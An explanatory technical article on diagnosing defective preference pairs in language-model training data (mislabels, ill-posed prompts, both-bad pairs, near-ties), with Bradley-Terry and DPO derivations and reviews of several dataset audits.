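# Diagnosing a bad preference pair: wrong label, ill-posed prompt, two bad responses or near-tie

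## What a preference pair is and four ways it can be bad

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. The response marked as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs because much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or a sensible length, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. Many pairs are bad, and preference data cleaning is the work of finding them, working out what is wrong, and correcting or removing them.

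The label can come from a person or from an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. In HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that many cleaning studies use, people chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, describes an AI judge that rates each candidate response from 1 to 10. AI judges are easier to set up than a panel of people, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that their preferences differ substantially from human ones and sometimes follow superficial features such as length.

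Other labels come from a rule that does not depend on the text of the responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired responses from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and always marked the larger model's response as chosen, knowing that the smaller model would sometimes do better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI later trained its open model Olmo 3 on 125,000 pairs labeled by this rule and another 125,000 labeled by a GPT judge.

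### What one label does to a model

Most training on preference pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score s(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring response a to response b is

P(a beats b | x) = exp s(x, a) / [exp s(x, a) + exp s(x, b)] = σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and no particular score marks a response as acceptable.

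A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out such a score. For a pair with chosen response c and rejected response r, its training loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

loss = −ln σ(m), with m = s(x, c) − s(x, r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and m is the margin. The developer averages this loss over all pairs and adjusts the network to lower it. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, the reference model.

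Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the reinforcement-learning goal just described. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives to a response, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best model for that goal gives each response a probability π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β). Solving for the score yields β ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves

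m = β ln[π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)] − β ln[π(r | x)/π₀(r | x)]

with π now standing for the language model in training. The DPO loss is again −ln σ(m). The language model's own probabilities have taken the place of the scores.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1 and the rejected response a score of 3. The margin m is −2, the model's probability for the recorded label is σ(−2) = 0.119, and the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)), or −0.88. If the two scores could move freely, one training step of size 1 would raise the chosen response to 1.88 and lower the rejected one to 2.12, shrinking the gap from 2 to 0.24. With the opposite label, the margin would be +2, the loss would be 0.13, and each score would move by only 0.12, in the other direction. In a real network the scores share parameters, so the step also shifts the scores of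 other responses that resemble these two.

For DPO the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β σ(−m) [∇ ln π(c | x) − ∇ ln π(r | x)]

where ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes response y more likely. A training step goes against the gradient, so it moves the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, with weight σ(−m). At the very first step π equals π₀, the margin is zero, and every pair gets the same weight of 0.5, however good or bad the record. Later the weights spread out. With β at 0.1, the margin reaches −2 if, for example, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 10 since the start and that of the rejected response has risen by 10. The weight is then 0.88.

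Rafailov and colleagues wanted this behaviour because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and they found that the language model could degenerate without the weight. But once a model has learned from other data to favour the better response by a margin of 2, a wrong label gets more than seven times the weight of a right one.

### The four defects

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines low-quality preference data as having a fault in the prompt, the responses, or the label. In a fourth kind of bad pair, the prompt and responses are acceptable, but the responses hardly differ.

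In a mislabeled pair, one response is clearly better, but the other is labeled as better. Suppose the prompt asks for 15% of 80, and the two responses are 12 and 15. If 15 is labeled as better, training on the pair pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Geng and colleagues showed the effect using a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Their small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised this to 81.1. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. On real data, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, sorted HH by the average margin that ten reward models gave each pair, then trained a fresh reward model on each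 tenth of the data. The tenths with the lowest margins produced reward models that did worse than guessing. Some of that follows from the sorting, which groups together the pairs that conflict with the rest, so the headings experiment is the cleaner demonstration.

Real responses differ in more than one way, though. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on mathematics pairs in which the chosen solution had the wrong final answer and the rejected solution had the right one. The model still improved slightly on mathematics tests. A wrong label trains the model in the wrong direction on the quality it misjudges, but the model may learn something harmless or even useful from the other differences between the responses.

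An ill-posed prompt is too vague, empty or incomplete to give a basis for calling either response better. For example, a user writes "Which one should I take?" and attaches nothing. One response recommends the earlier train, the other recommends the statistics course, and the label favours the train. The model then learns to prefer an arbitrary guess about what the user meant. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) reports real cases in HH, including bare greetings and a request to guess the colour of the user's eyes. A vague prompt is not always ill-posed in this sense. If one response to "Which one should I take?" had asked what the options were, a labeler would have had a good reason to prefer it.

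These accidents do more harm when something systematic decides the labels, because their effects add up across pairs. When labelers pick at random, the effects roughly cancel. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated the systematic effect for labels assigned by the model-size rule. If a share p of the larger model's responses and a share q of the smaller model's have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy ½ + ½|p − q|. With bullet points in 80% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's, the accuracy is 75%, and collecting more pairs does not reduce it. In their experiments, a small Olmo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on pairs from many models labeled by an AI judge, but lost 0.1 when trained on pairs from just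 two models. Geng and colleagues had earlier matched a strong recipe with two-model data, so the damage evidently depends on which models are used. A rule like this also labels pairs from ill-posed prompts as readily as any others.

In a both-bad pair, neither response is acceptable, even if one is better than the other. For example, a user asks for research on coffee and sleep. One response cites a study that does not exist, the other gives a recipe for coffee cake, and the labeler chooses the first. The model learns to prefer whichever failure the labeler thought was less bad. Often the label doesn't reflect even that judgment. Yeh and colleagues point out that labelers without a "both are bad" option have to choose arbitrarily when both responses are harmful or irrelevant.

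The loss does not reflect whether both responses fail, for the reason Pukdee and colleagues give. Scores of 3 and 1 have the same margin as scores of −7 and −9, and therefore the same loss. But two weak responses can still show a direction of improvement. In the headings experiment, both responses had fewer headings than the model already wrote, and the model still learned to write more. Lee and colleagues also tried pairs of two wrong mathematics solutions, which gave the smallest gain of the four combinations they tested, from about 71.1% to 71.9%. A both-bad pair helps if the less bad response is better in some way that carries over to good answers, and an invented study has little such advantage over a cake recipe.

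A near-tie is a pair whose responses differ too little in quality for a reliable preference. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the responses are "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and the label favours the second. People and AI judges will pick a winner if they are required to. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored responses one at a time on a ten-point scale, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points. It still picked winners when it compared responses directly, but on many questions with almost no gap, the winner changed from run to run. Near-ties also become harder to avoid as models improve. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, found that DPO needed a strong contrast between the two responses. The developers suspected that the models writing the responses had all become too good to provide one.

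The model learns an exaggerated difference from a near-tie. If 55 of 100 judges would prefer the second answer about Canberra, the correct margin is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. For an exact tie it is zero, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show for DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. But the record holds only one vote, and the loss, −ln σ(m), keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin is large enough. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain that a true preference of 80% looks like 100% after a single observation, and the ideal DPO model would then never produce the losing response. Early stopping and the influence of other pairs keep training well short of that extreme, but the exaggeration is still measurable in reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*,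 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on majority labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

People easily confuse near-ties with both-bad pairs, since neither gives a clear preference. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) presents a training method that treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie, where "tie" covers two good responses as well as two bad ones. That is reasonable for a training loss, which uses only the direction of the preference, but it is less helpful to someone repairing the data, because the bad responses need replacing. The annotation guideline in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) separates the two cases, using "Tie" for responses of comparably high quality and "Both Fail" for responses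 with substantive faults, such as fabricated references.

### Why one remedy cannot serve all four

Flipping the label is the right repair for the sum about 15% of 80. On the coffee question, it only teaches the model to prefer a cake recipe to an invented study. Neither response is a good answer, so the model can't learn from the pair what one looks like, whichever label we choose. The other remedies also fix only some kinds of bad pair.

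| Defect | Flip the label | Record a tie | Rewrite the text | Drop the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled pair | Restores the true order | Hides a real difference | Changes text that had no fault | Throws away a usable comparison |
| Ill-posed prompt | Favours the other guess | Puts two guesses level | Works if it supplies the missing context | Removes the accident |
| Both-bad pair | Favours the other failure | Puts two failures level | Supplies an acceptable response | Removes the failures, and a prompt the model may need |
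| Near-tie | Exaggerates in the other direction | Matches the facts | Can create a real difference | Removes the exaggeration, and the evidence that the two are about equal |

Dropping a bad pair does the least damage whichever fault it has, which helps explain why it is popular, but it also discards pairs that someone could have fixed.

### Divided pairs, and pairs with several defects

In a divided pair, annotators hold firm but opposite preferences, which can look like an error but is not one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Some people prefer the detailed answer and others prefer the short one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction for labeling in general. It treats disagreement from inattention or unclear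 instructions as noise that a better procedure can remove, and disagreement from people's own beliefs and experiences as signal worth keeping.

When each pair has one label, a divided pair is easy to mistake for a mislabeled one. A second reader disagrees with the first and somebody flips the label, which only changes whose taste the model learns. When each pair has many labels, a divided pair can be mistaken for a near-tie, because the Bradley-Terry model gives an even split a margin of zero whether the annotators were indifferent or strongly disagreed. In practice, reward models do not produce that zero margin. Zhang and colleagues found that standard ones favoured one response in divided pairs about as decisively as in pairs where annotators agreed.

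A pair can have several defects at once. In a both-bad pair, the less bad response may be labeled as rejected, which makes the pair mislabeled too, or the two responses may be equally poor, which makes it a near-tie. The diagnosis can also depend on the acceptability threshold, the minimum quality a judge would accept. In one HH example from Yeh and colleagues, a user who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people; the chosen response offers to refer the user elsewhere, and the rejected one recites sociology. An annotator with high standards would call both useless, while one with lower standards would find the chosen response slightly better. Vague prompts tend to produce both poor responses and careless labels. Flipping the label on such a pair before fixing its prompt may be wasted work, because a clearer prompt can change which response is better.

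## What people found when they re-examined preference data

Researchers estimate how common these defects are through audits, in which they re-judge some of the pairs in a released dataset. Two detailed human audits seem to contradict each other, but much of the conflict comes from how each team picked its pairs. Yeh and colleagues examined HH and found clear labeling mistakes and pairs with no acceptable response. Zhang and colleagues examined two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and concluded that most disagreement comes from taste or from prompts with more than one reasonable reading.

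### A second opinion on HH

HH has only one label per pair, so the data can't show whether other people would have agreed with it. Yeh and colleagues used reward models in place of second readers. They chose eight models with high scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A pair's committee vote is the number of these models that favoured the chosen response. The vote was zero in 7.11% of pairs, meaning all eight models favoured the rejected response, and low in another 18.66%. Together, these pairs make up about a quarter of the dataset.

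Seven of the eight reward models started from a Llama or Mistral language model, so their votes are not independent, and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. However, at least five had trained on HH itself, among other data, which pulls them towards HH's labels and makes a unanimous vote against one of those labels stronger evidence. If no model agrees with a pair's label, that label fits the rest of the data very badly, either because the labeler made a mistake or because the labeler had unusual but sincere preferences.

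To find out which, the researchers divided the data into four groups by committee vote and drew 40 pairs from each. Three annotators judged these 160 pairs afresh. They could choose either response or answer "both are good" or "both are bad", two options the original labelers did not have. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the results.

The most obvious problem is mislabeling. In one pair, a user who likes the idea of board games on a date asks for other recommendations. The chosen response offers to invent a custom board game, while the rejected one lists dancing, hikes and cooking together. In other pairs, the prompt is a subjective question with too little context. For example, a user asks for more places to visit in San Diego, and one response recommends Legoland while the other recommends shopping and craft beer.

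Annotators may also apply different criteria. In one example, a user wants a program that reads epub books aloud. The chosen response asks about budget and format, while the rejected one names two products. Yeh and colleagues attribute this split to a preference for precise answers over quick ones. But the user had already given the format, and the rejected response stops mid-sentence, so a stricter reader might have called both bad.

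People who use the same criterion can still have different thresholds. When a user asked when Black Friday sales start, one answer was that it depends on the business, and the other was that sales generally don't start until November. Some annotators called both answers good and others called both bad. The remaining two sources are failures of the responses themselves. Both responses may be harmful, as when a user plans to rob a neighbour and gets advice on timing from each. Or both may be false or irrelevant, as when neither shows any understanding of the user's pun about six, seven and eight.

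| Source of unreliability | Pairs on which the three annotators disagreed | Pairs they agreed were both bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, lack of context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 4% | 36% |

When the annotators disagreed with each other, 94% of the cases were due to subjectivity, criteria or thresholds, and hardly any to mislabeling. Mislabeling accounted for 64% of a much narrower set, the pairs with a committee vote of zero on which the new annotators' majority also opposed the recorded label. The researchers had drawn only 40 zero-vote pairs, so the 64% represents at most 25 pairs. If 64% of all zero-vote pairs in HH were mislabeled, they would make up 4.6% of the dataset (0.64 × 7.11%). Their true share is smaller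 if the new annotators agreed with some of the recorded labels or called both responses bad. Mislabeled pairs with higher votes would add to the total, but their number can't be estimated from the 64%.

A random sample is a better basis for estimating an overall error rate. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) included one in a newer audit of HH that used AI judges instead of people. Their main aim was to test a way of flagging suspect pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each flagged pair with a similar one that seemed to contradict it and judged which, if either, was at fault. It found fault with 32.4% of the flagged training pairs and 14.9% of 1,490 chosen at random. In HH's test data, it found fault with 18.4% of the random pairs. Most of the confirmed errors in the training data were reversed labels (2,890 pairs), and in another 974 pairs both responses were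 faulty.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues also gave the test pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on only 48%. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test data, at least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Showing the judge a contradicting neighbour may also make it more likely to find fault. The rate of about 15% for random pairs therefore comes from a single strict judge, and requiring all three models to agree would probably make it several times smaller.

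### Why annotators split on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Public preference datasets usually contain only one annotator's choice or a majority label, which hides any disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual votes behind two of them. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

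They counted a pair as divided if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. Overall agreement between annotators was modest, with a weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

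Under this rule, a pair can count as divided without firm preferences on both sides, since one strong vote against one slight vote is enough. In the test sets that Zhang and colleagues used later, only 74 of 178 divided pairs from MultiPref and 69 of 147 from HelpSteer2 had a significant preference on each side. Some of the others may be closer to near-ties, or to pairs with an agreed winner and one mild dissenter.

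The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs per dataset to check whether they applied the categories the same way. Their agreement on the full set of causes for a pair was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to about 160%.

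| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
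| Capabilities | Declaring a task impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a fault in a response matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as style (including length and complexity) and differing interpretations of the prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. In their example of an underspecified task, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response describes such a server, and the other plays the part by displaying a command prompt. Both readings are sensible, so an annotator's choice depends on which one they had in mind. The share of disagreements from each cause also depends on what users asked. MultiPref includes prompts from a set that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness, so refusals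 are a common cause there but a rare one in HelpSteer2.

The taxonomy may overstate the role of taste. The coders inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and since two responses nearly always differ in length, verbosity is an easy cause to assign. None of the ten categories covers a labeler who clicked the wrong button or didn't read to the end. The "errors" category covers faults in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, so its 14% and 24% are not rates of mislabeling. The example for this category is a number theory question about finding a generator of a multiplicative group. One response offers a factoring method and the other a method for listing primes. Neither finds a generator, so both responses appear to be bad.

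### What reward models and AI judges do with divided pairs

Standard reward models favour one response about as firmly when annotators disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's vote. The table shows the average win probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

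| Test pairs | MultiPref, trained on majority labels | MultiPref, trained on every vote | HelpSteer2, trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2, trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Some confidence about divided pairs is correct, since a three-to-one split favours one response. Training on each annotator's label as a separate example made the model less confident about all pairs alike, so it still did not distinguish divided pairs from the rest. This may be because the model generalises from features such as length. If most annotators prefer the longer response in most pairs, the model learns to give long responses high scores, whether or not people would split over them.

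A developer therefore can't find divided pairs by looking for small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Detectors based on small margins scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, including when the margins came from two strong public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron.

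They got better results by having the reward model predict a spread of opinion as well as a score. In one version each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits these to the whole range of votes, including ties and slight preferences. For responses A and B, the detector computes

d = |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B))

where λ is a weight that the researchers tuned on separate data. A low d marks a pair as probably divided, because the predicted spread of opinion is large compared with the difference in quality. This gave an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, and reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is a real improvement, and the mean-and-spread model was as accurate as before at picking the preferred response, but a detector at this level still confuses many agreed pairs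 with divided ones.

AI judges have a similar problem, in that they often pick a winner when people are divided. With the judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators were divided, 73% where they agreed on a winner and 43% where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. In a separate test on vague prompts, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.5 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. Using such a judge to overrule human labels will make some divided pairs look mislabelled, mostly in favour of the same kinds of response.

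### The same annotator, asked twice

Both human audits assume that annotators who disagree each have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this in *Position* (2026), drawing on survey research that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He thought they had no opinion and answered anyway.

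Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and propose a treatment for each. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference to report, and they suggest excluding or down-weighting it. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot, so it changes with whatever happens to stand out, and they suggest redesigning the question that produced it. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, when annotators are confused by it or misread it, and they suggest fixing the task or screening the annotators. Only a genuine preference reflects a lasting view, though that view may be weak, and they suggest training on these.

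The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated model responses. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers found cases where the same person had rated two identical or similar items, and called a gap of 15 points or more inconsistent. By that measure, 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

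The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56% of cases, compared with 20% of cases overall. Both can be true only if a minority of fairly consistent annotators supplied most of the repeated items, so neither number describes annotators in general. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test of consistency. In those, 12.5% of the ratings differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different technical wording.

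Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They put 25 (57%) down to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to measurement artifacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator had rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another had given 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. They note that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, but this is close to true by definition, since they identified non-attitudes largely by the absence of anything to have a view about. The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

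Annotators' inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms. Those with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This large effect doesn't establish that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could partly explain the pattern. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

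Other work found similar instability. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of annotator disagreement by Xu and Jurgens, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that about 60% of feedback data could give contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators scored responses separately or ranked them. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because many of the contradictions may be a tie by one method and a winner by the other. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the judges in that study, called the responses equal in 47% of its rankings and 57% of its ratings. The method still matters when comparing datasets. The MultiPref labels come from direct comparisons and the HelpSteer2 labels from separate scores, which may explain some of the gap between their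 shares of divided pairs, 39% and 24%.

None of this transfers directly to preference pairs, because Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of single items. They accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier, and can produce stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their findings are most relevant to questions about values and to pairs where the annotator had little basis for choosing, such as greetings and near-ties.

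### How the typologies fit the four defects

The categories in these studies overlap with the four defects, but few of them match exactly.

| Kind of pair | Yeh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Ghafouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled pair | Mislabeling | No category | Measurement artifact, if the annotator misread |
| Ill-posed prompt | Part of "subjectivity and lack of context" | Part of "task underspecification" | Non-attitude, if the content gives no basis for a view |
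| Both-bad pair | Harmful, false or irrelevant responses on both sides | Part of "errors" | No category |
| Near-tie | Part of "different thresholds" | Partly left out by the selection rule | Non-attitude or constructed preference |
| Divided pair | Different criteria; the rest of "subjectivity" | Style, refusals, most of "task underspecification" | Genuine preference |

The clearest conflict is over vague prompts. Yeh and colleagues count missing context as a source of unreliable labels, while Zhang and colleagues see an underspecified task as a legitimate reason for people to disagree. Both descriptions can fit the same pair. The San Diego request gives little context, but each response is a fair answer and someone who knew the user's tastes could easily choose between them, so it is a divided pair more than an ill-posed one. A bare "Hello" is closer to ill-posed, because knowing more about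 the user would not help much in choosing between responses.

Disagreements about the acceptability threshold fit the four defects badly because they concern how good a response must be, rather than which response is better. One annotator may say "both are bad" and another that the chosen response is slightly better, even if they agree completely about which response is less bad. A dataset like HH doesn't record this kind of disagreement because the labeler has to pick a winner. The largest category of disagreement that Yeh and colleagues found, at 37%, is therefore so large partly because they gave their annotators extra options.

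Unlike the four defects, which describe the pair, non-attitudes and constructed preferences describe the annotator's state of mind. One person may have a settled view about whether a neutral answer on Kanye is evasive, and another may make one up on the spot, but we can't tell which from a single label. Xu and Jurgens address this by sorting the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and separating random from systematic variation within them. They stress that the factors interact, so an ambiguous text may divide annotators only under certain instructions.

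Researchers also disagree about what to do when people understand a criterion differently. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each answers consistently, so asking them twice doesn't reveal the difference. Yeh and colleagues would record the different criteria, and Zhang and colleagues would want a model to reflect both views. Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a failure of measurement and improve the instructions, because the two people are answering different questions. But tighter instructions can distort the labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a study of television violence whose researchers worked so hard for agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series, a result few viewers would have agreed with. Clearer instructions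 make sense for a criterion the developer can define, such as factual accuracy, but they may just hide the disagreement over one that depends on the user, such as how much detail is welcome.

### Why one audit found errors and the other found taste

Yeh and colleagues selected pairs by how many of eight reward models agreed with the label. Pairs with zero votes made up a quarter of their sample but are only 7% of HH. Reward models trained on varied data tend to share broad patterns, such as favouring a response that addresses the question. A label that goes against all eight often breaks one of those patterns, as in the board-game pair, so a human reader can recognise it as a mistake. Divided pairs are less likely to get zero votes, unless the labeler preferred something that reward models consistently score low.

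Zhang and colleagues selected pairs on which annotators disagreed, which misses a different set of problems. If all four annotators overlook the same invented citation, their votes look unanimous and nobody inspects the pair. If one annotator is careless, the pair may be selected, but the coder sees a split vote and can usually find a reason why someone might have preferred either response. The method also excludes pairs of bad responses when the annotators agree on which is less bad.

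The HH audit provides the best evidence that selection matters. The dataset and annotators stayed the same, but the share of mislabeling was 2% or 64% depending on which pairs the researchers counted. The 2% figure comes from pairs on which people disagreed, and is largely what one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

The datasets probably contribute as well. HH dates from 2022, and many of its responses are evasive, made up or cut short. As models improve, fewer pairs should have one response that plainly fails, and more should differ mainly in length and format. Disagreements over labels would then come more from taste and less from error, even if labelers stayed equally careful.

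The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 40 pairs, the 64% has a margin of about 15. The coders' judgment adds uncertainty, as the epub example shows. Weighting Yeh and colleagues' four groups by their true sizes could give an estimate for all of HH, but it would be imprecise with 40 pairs per group. A developer who wants to know the rates in another dataset would do better to draw a random sample from it, collect several judgments per pair, and let annotators mark the two responses as tied or both bad.

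## Which questions separate one defect from another

Letting annotators mark two responses as tied or both bad provides information that ordinary labels never contain, no matter how many a developer collects. The Bradley-Terry model shows why, and the reason suggests which questions to ask when reviewing a pair again.

### What a label cannot reveal

Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the Bradley-Terry prediction, and the constant can be different for every prompt because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A million labels on one prompt would establish the gaps between its responses precisely without showing whether the responses were all excellent or all useless. A trained reward model still gives each response a definite score, but the labels don't determine whether that score is above or below zero.

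Researchers who measure image quality have the same problem. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) assigns a fixed score of 0 to one version of an image, ideally the undistorted original, and scores the other versions relative to it, but a preference pair contains no such reference.

A single label also shows which response someone preferred, but not by how much. Repeated votes can show the size of the difference only if people disagree. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that when all observers give the same answer, researchers can't reliably estimate how far apart two images are. Five votes out of five are likely if one response is far better, but they also occur one time in twenty when only 55% of people prefer it, a margin of just 0.2.

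### How an outside option fixes the scale

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give annotators a third choice, which is to reject both responses. Economists call this an outside option, and Rho and Lee adapt a model of choice by the economist Daniel McFadden. Each option has a value plus some random noise, and the annotator picks whichever comes out highest. The value of rejecting both is the acceptability threshold for that prompt, which may be higher for a factual question than for a creative one. Let R(x, y) be the score of a response minus this threshold. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the standard choice in such models, then

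P(choose a) = exp R(x, a) / [1 + exp R(x, a) + exp R(x, b)]

P(reject both) = 1 / [1 + exp R(x, a) + exp R(x, b)]

Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R(x, a) = ln[P(choose a) / P(reject both)]

Adding a constant to both scores now changes the predictions, because the 1 in the denominator stays the same. A response counts as acceptable if its R is positive, meaning people choose it more often than they reject both responses, and as unacceptable if its R is negative.

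Here are two invented pairs, each shown to 1,000 annotators who behave exactly as the model predicts.

| | R of response a | R of response b | Choose a | Choose b | Reject both | Share for a, ignoring rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good responses | 2 | 1 | 665 | 245 | 90 | 73% |
| Two bad responses | −2 | −3 | 114 | 42 | 844 | 73% |

With a forced choice, response a would win 73% of the time in both pairs, so nobody could tell the pairs apart. Counting rejections recovers response a's score, which is ln(665/90) = 2 in the first pair and ln(114/844) = −2 in the second.

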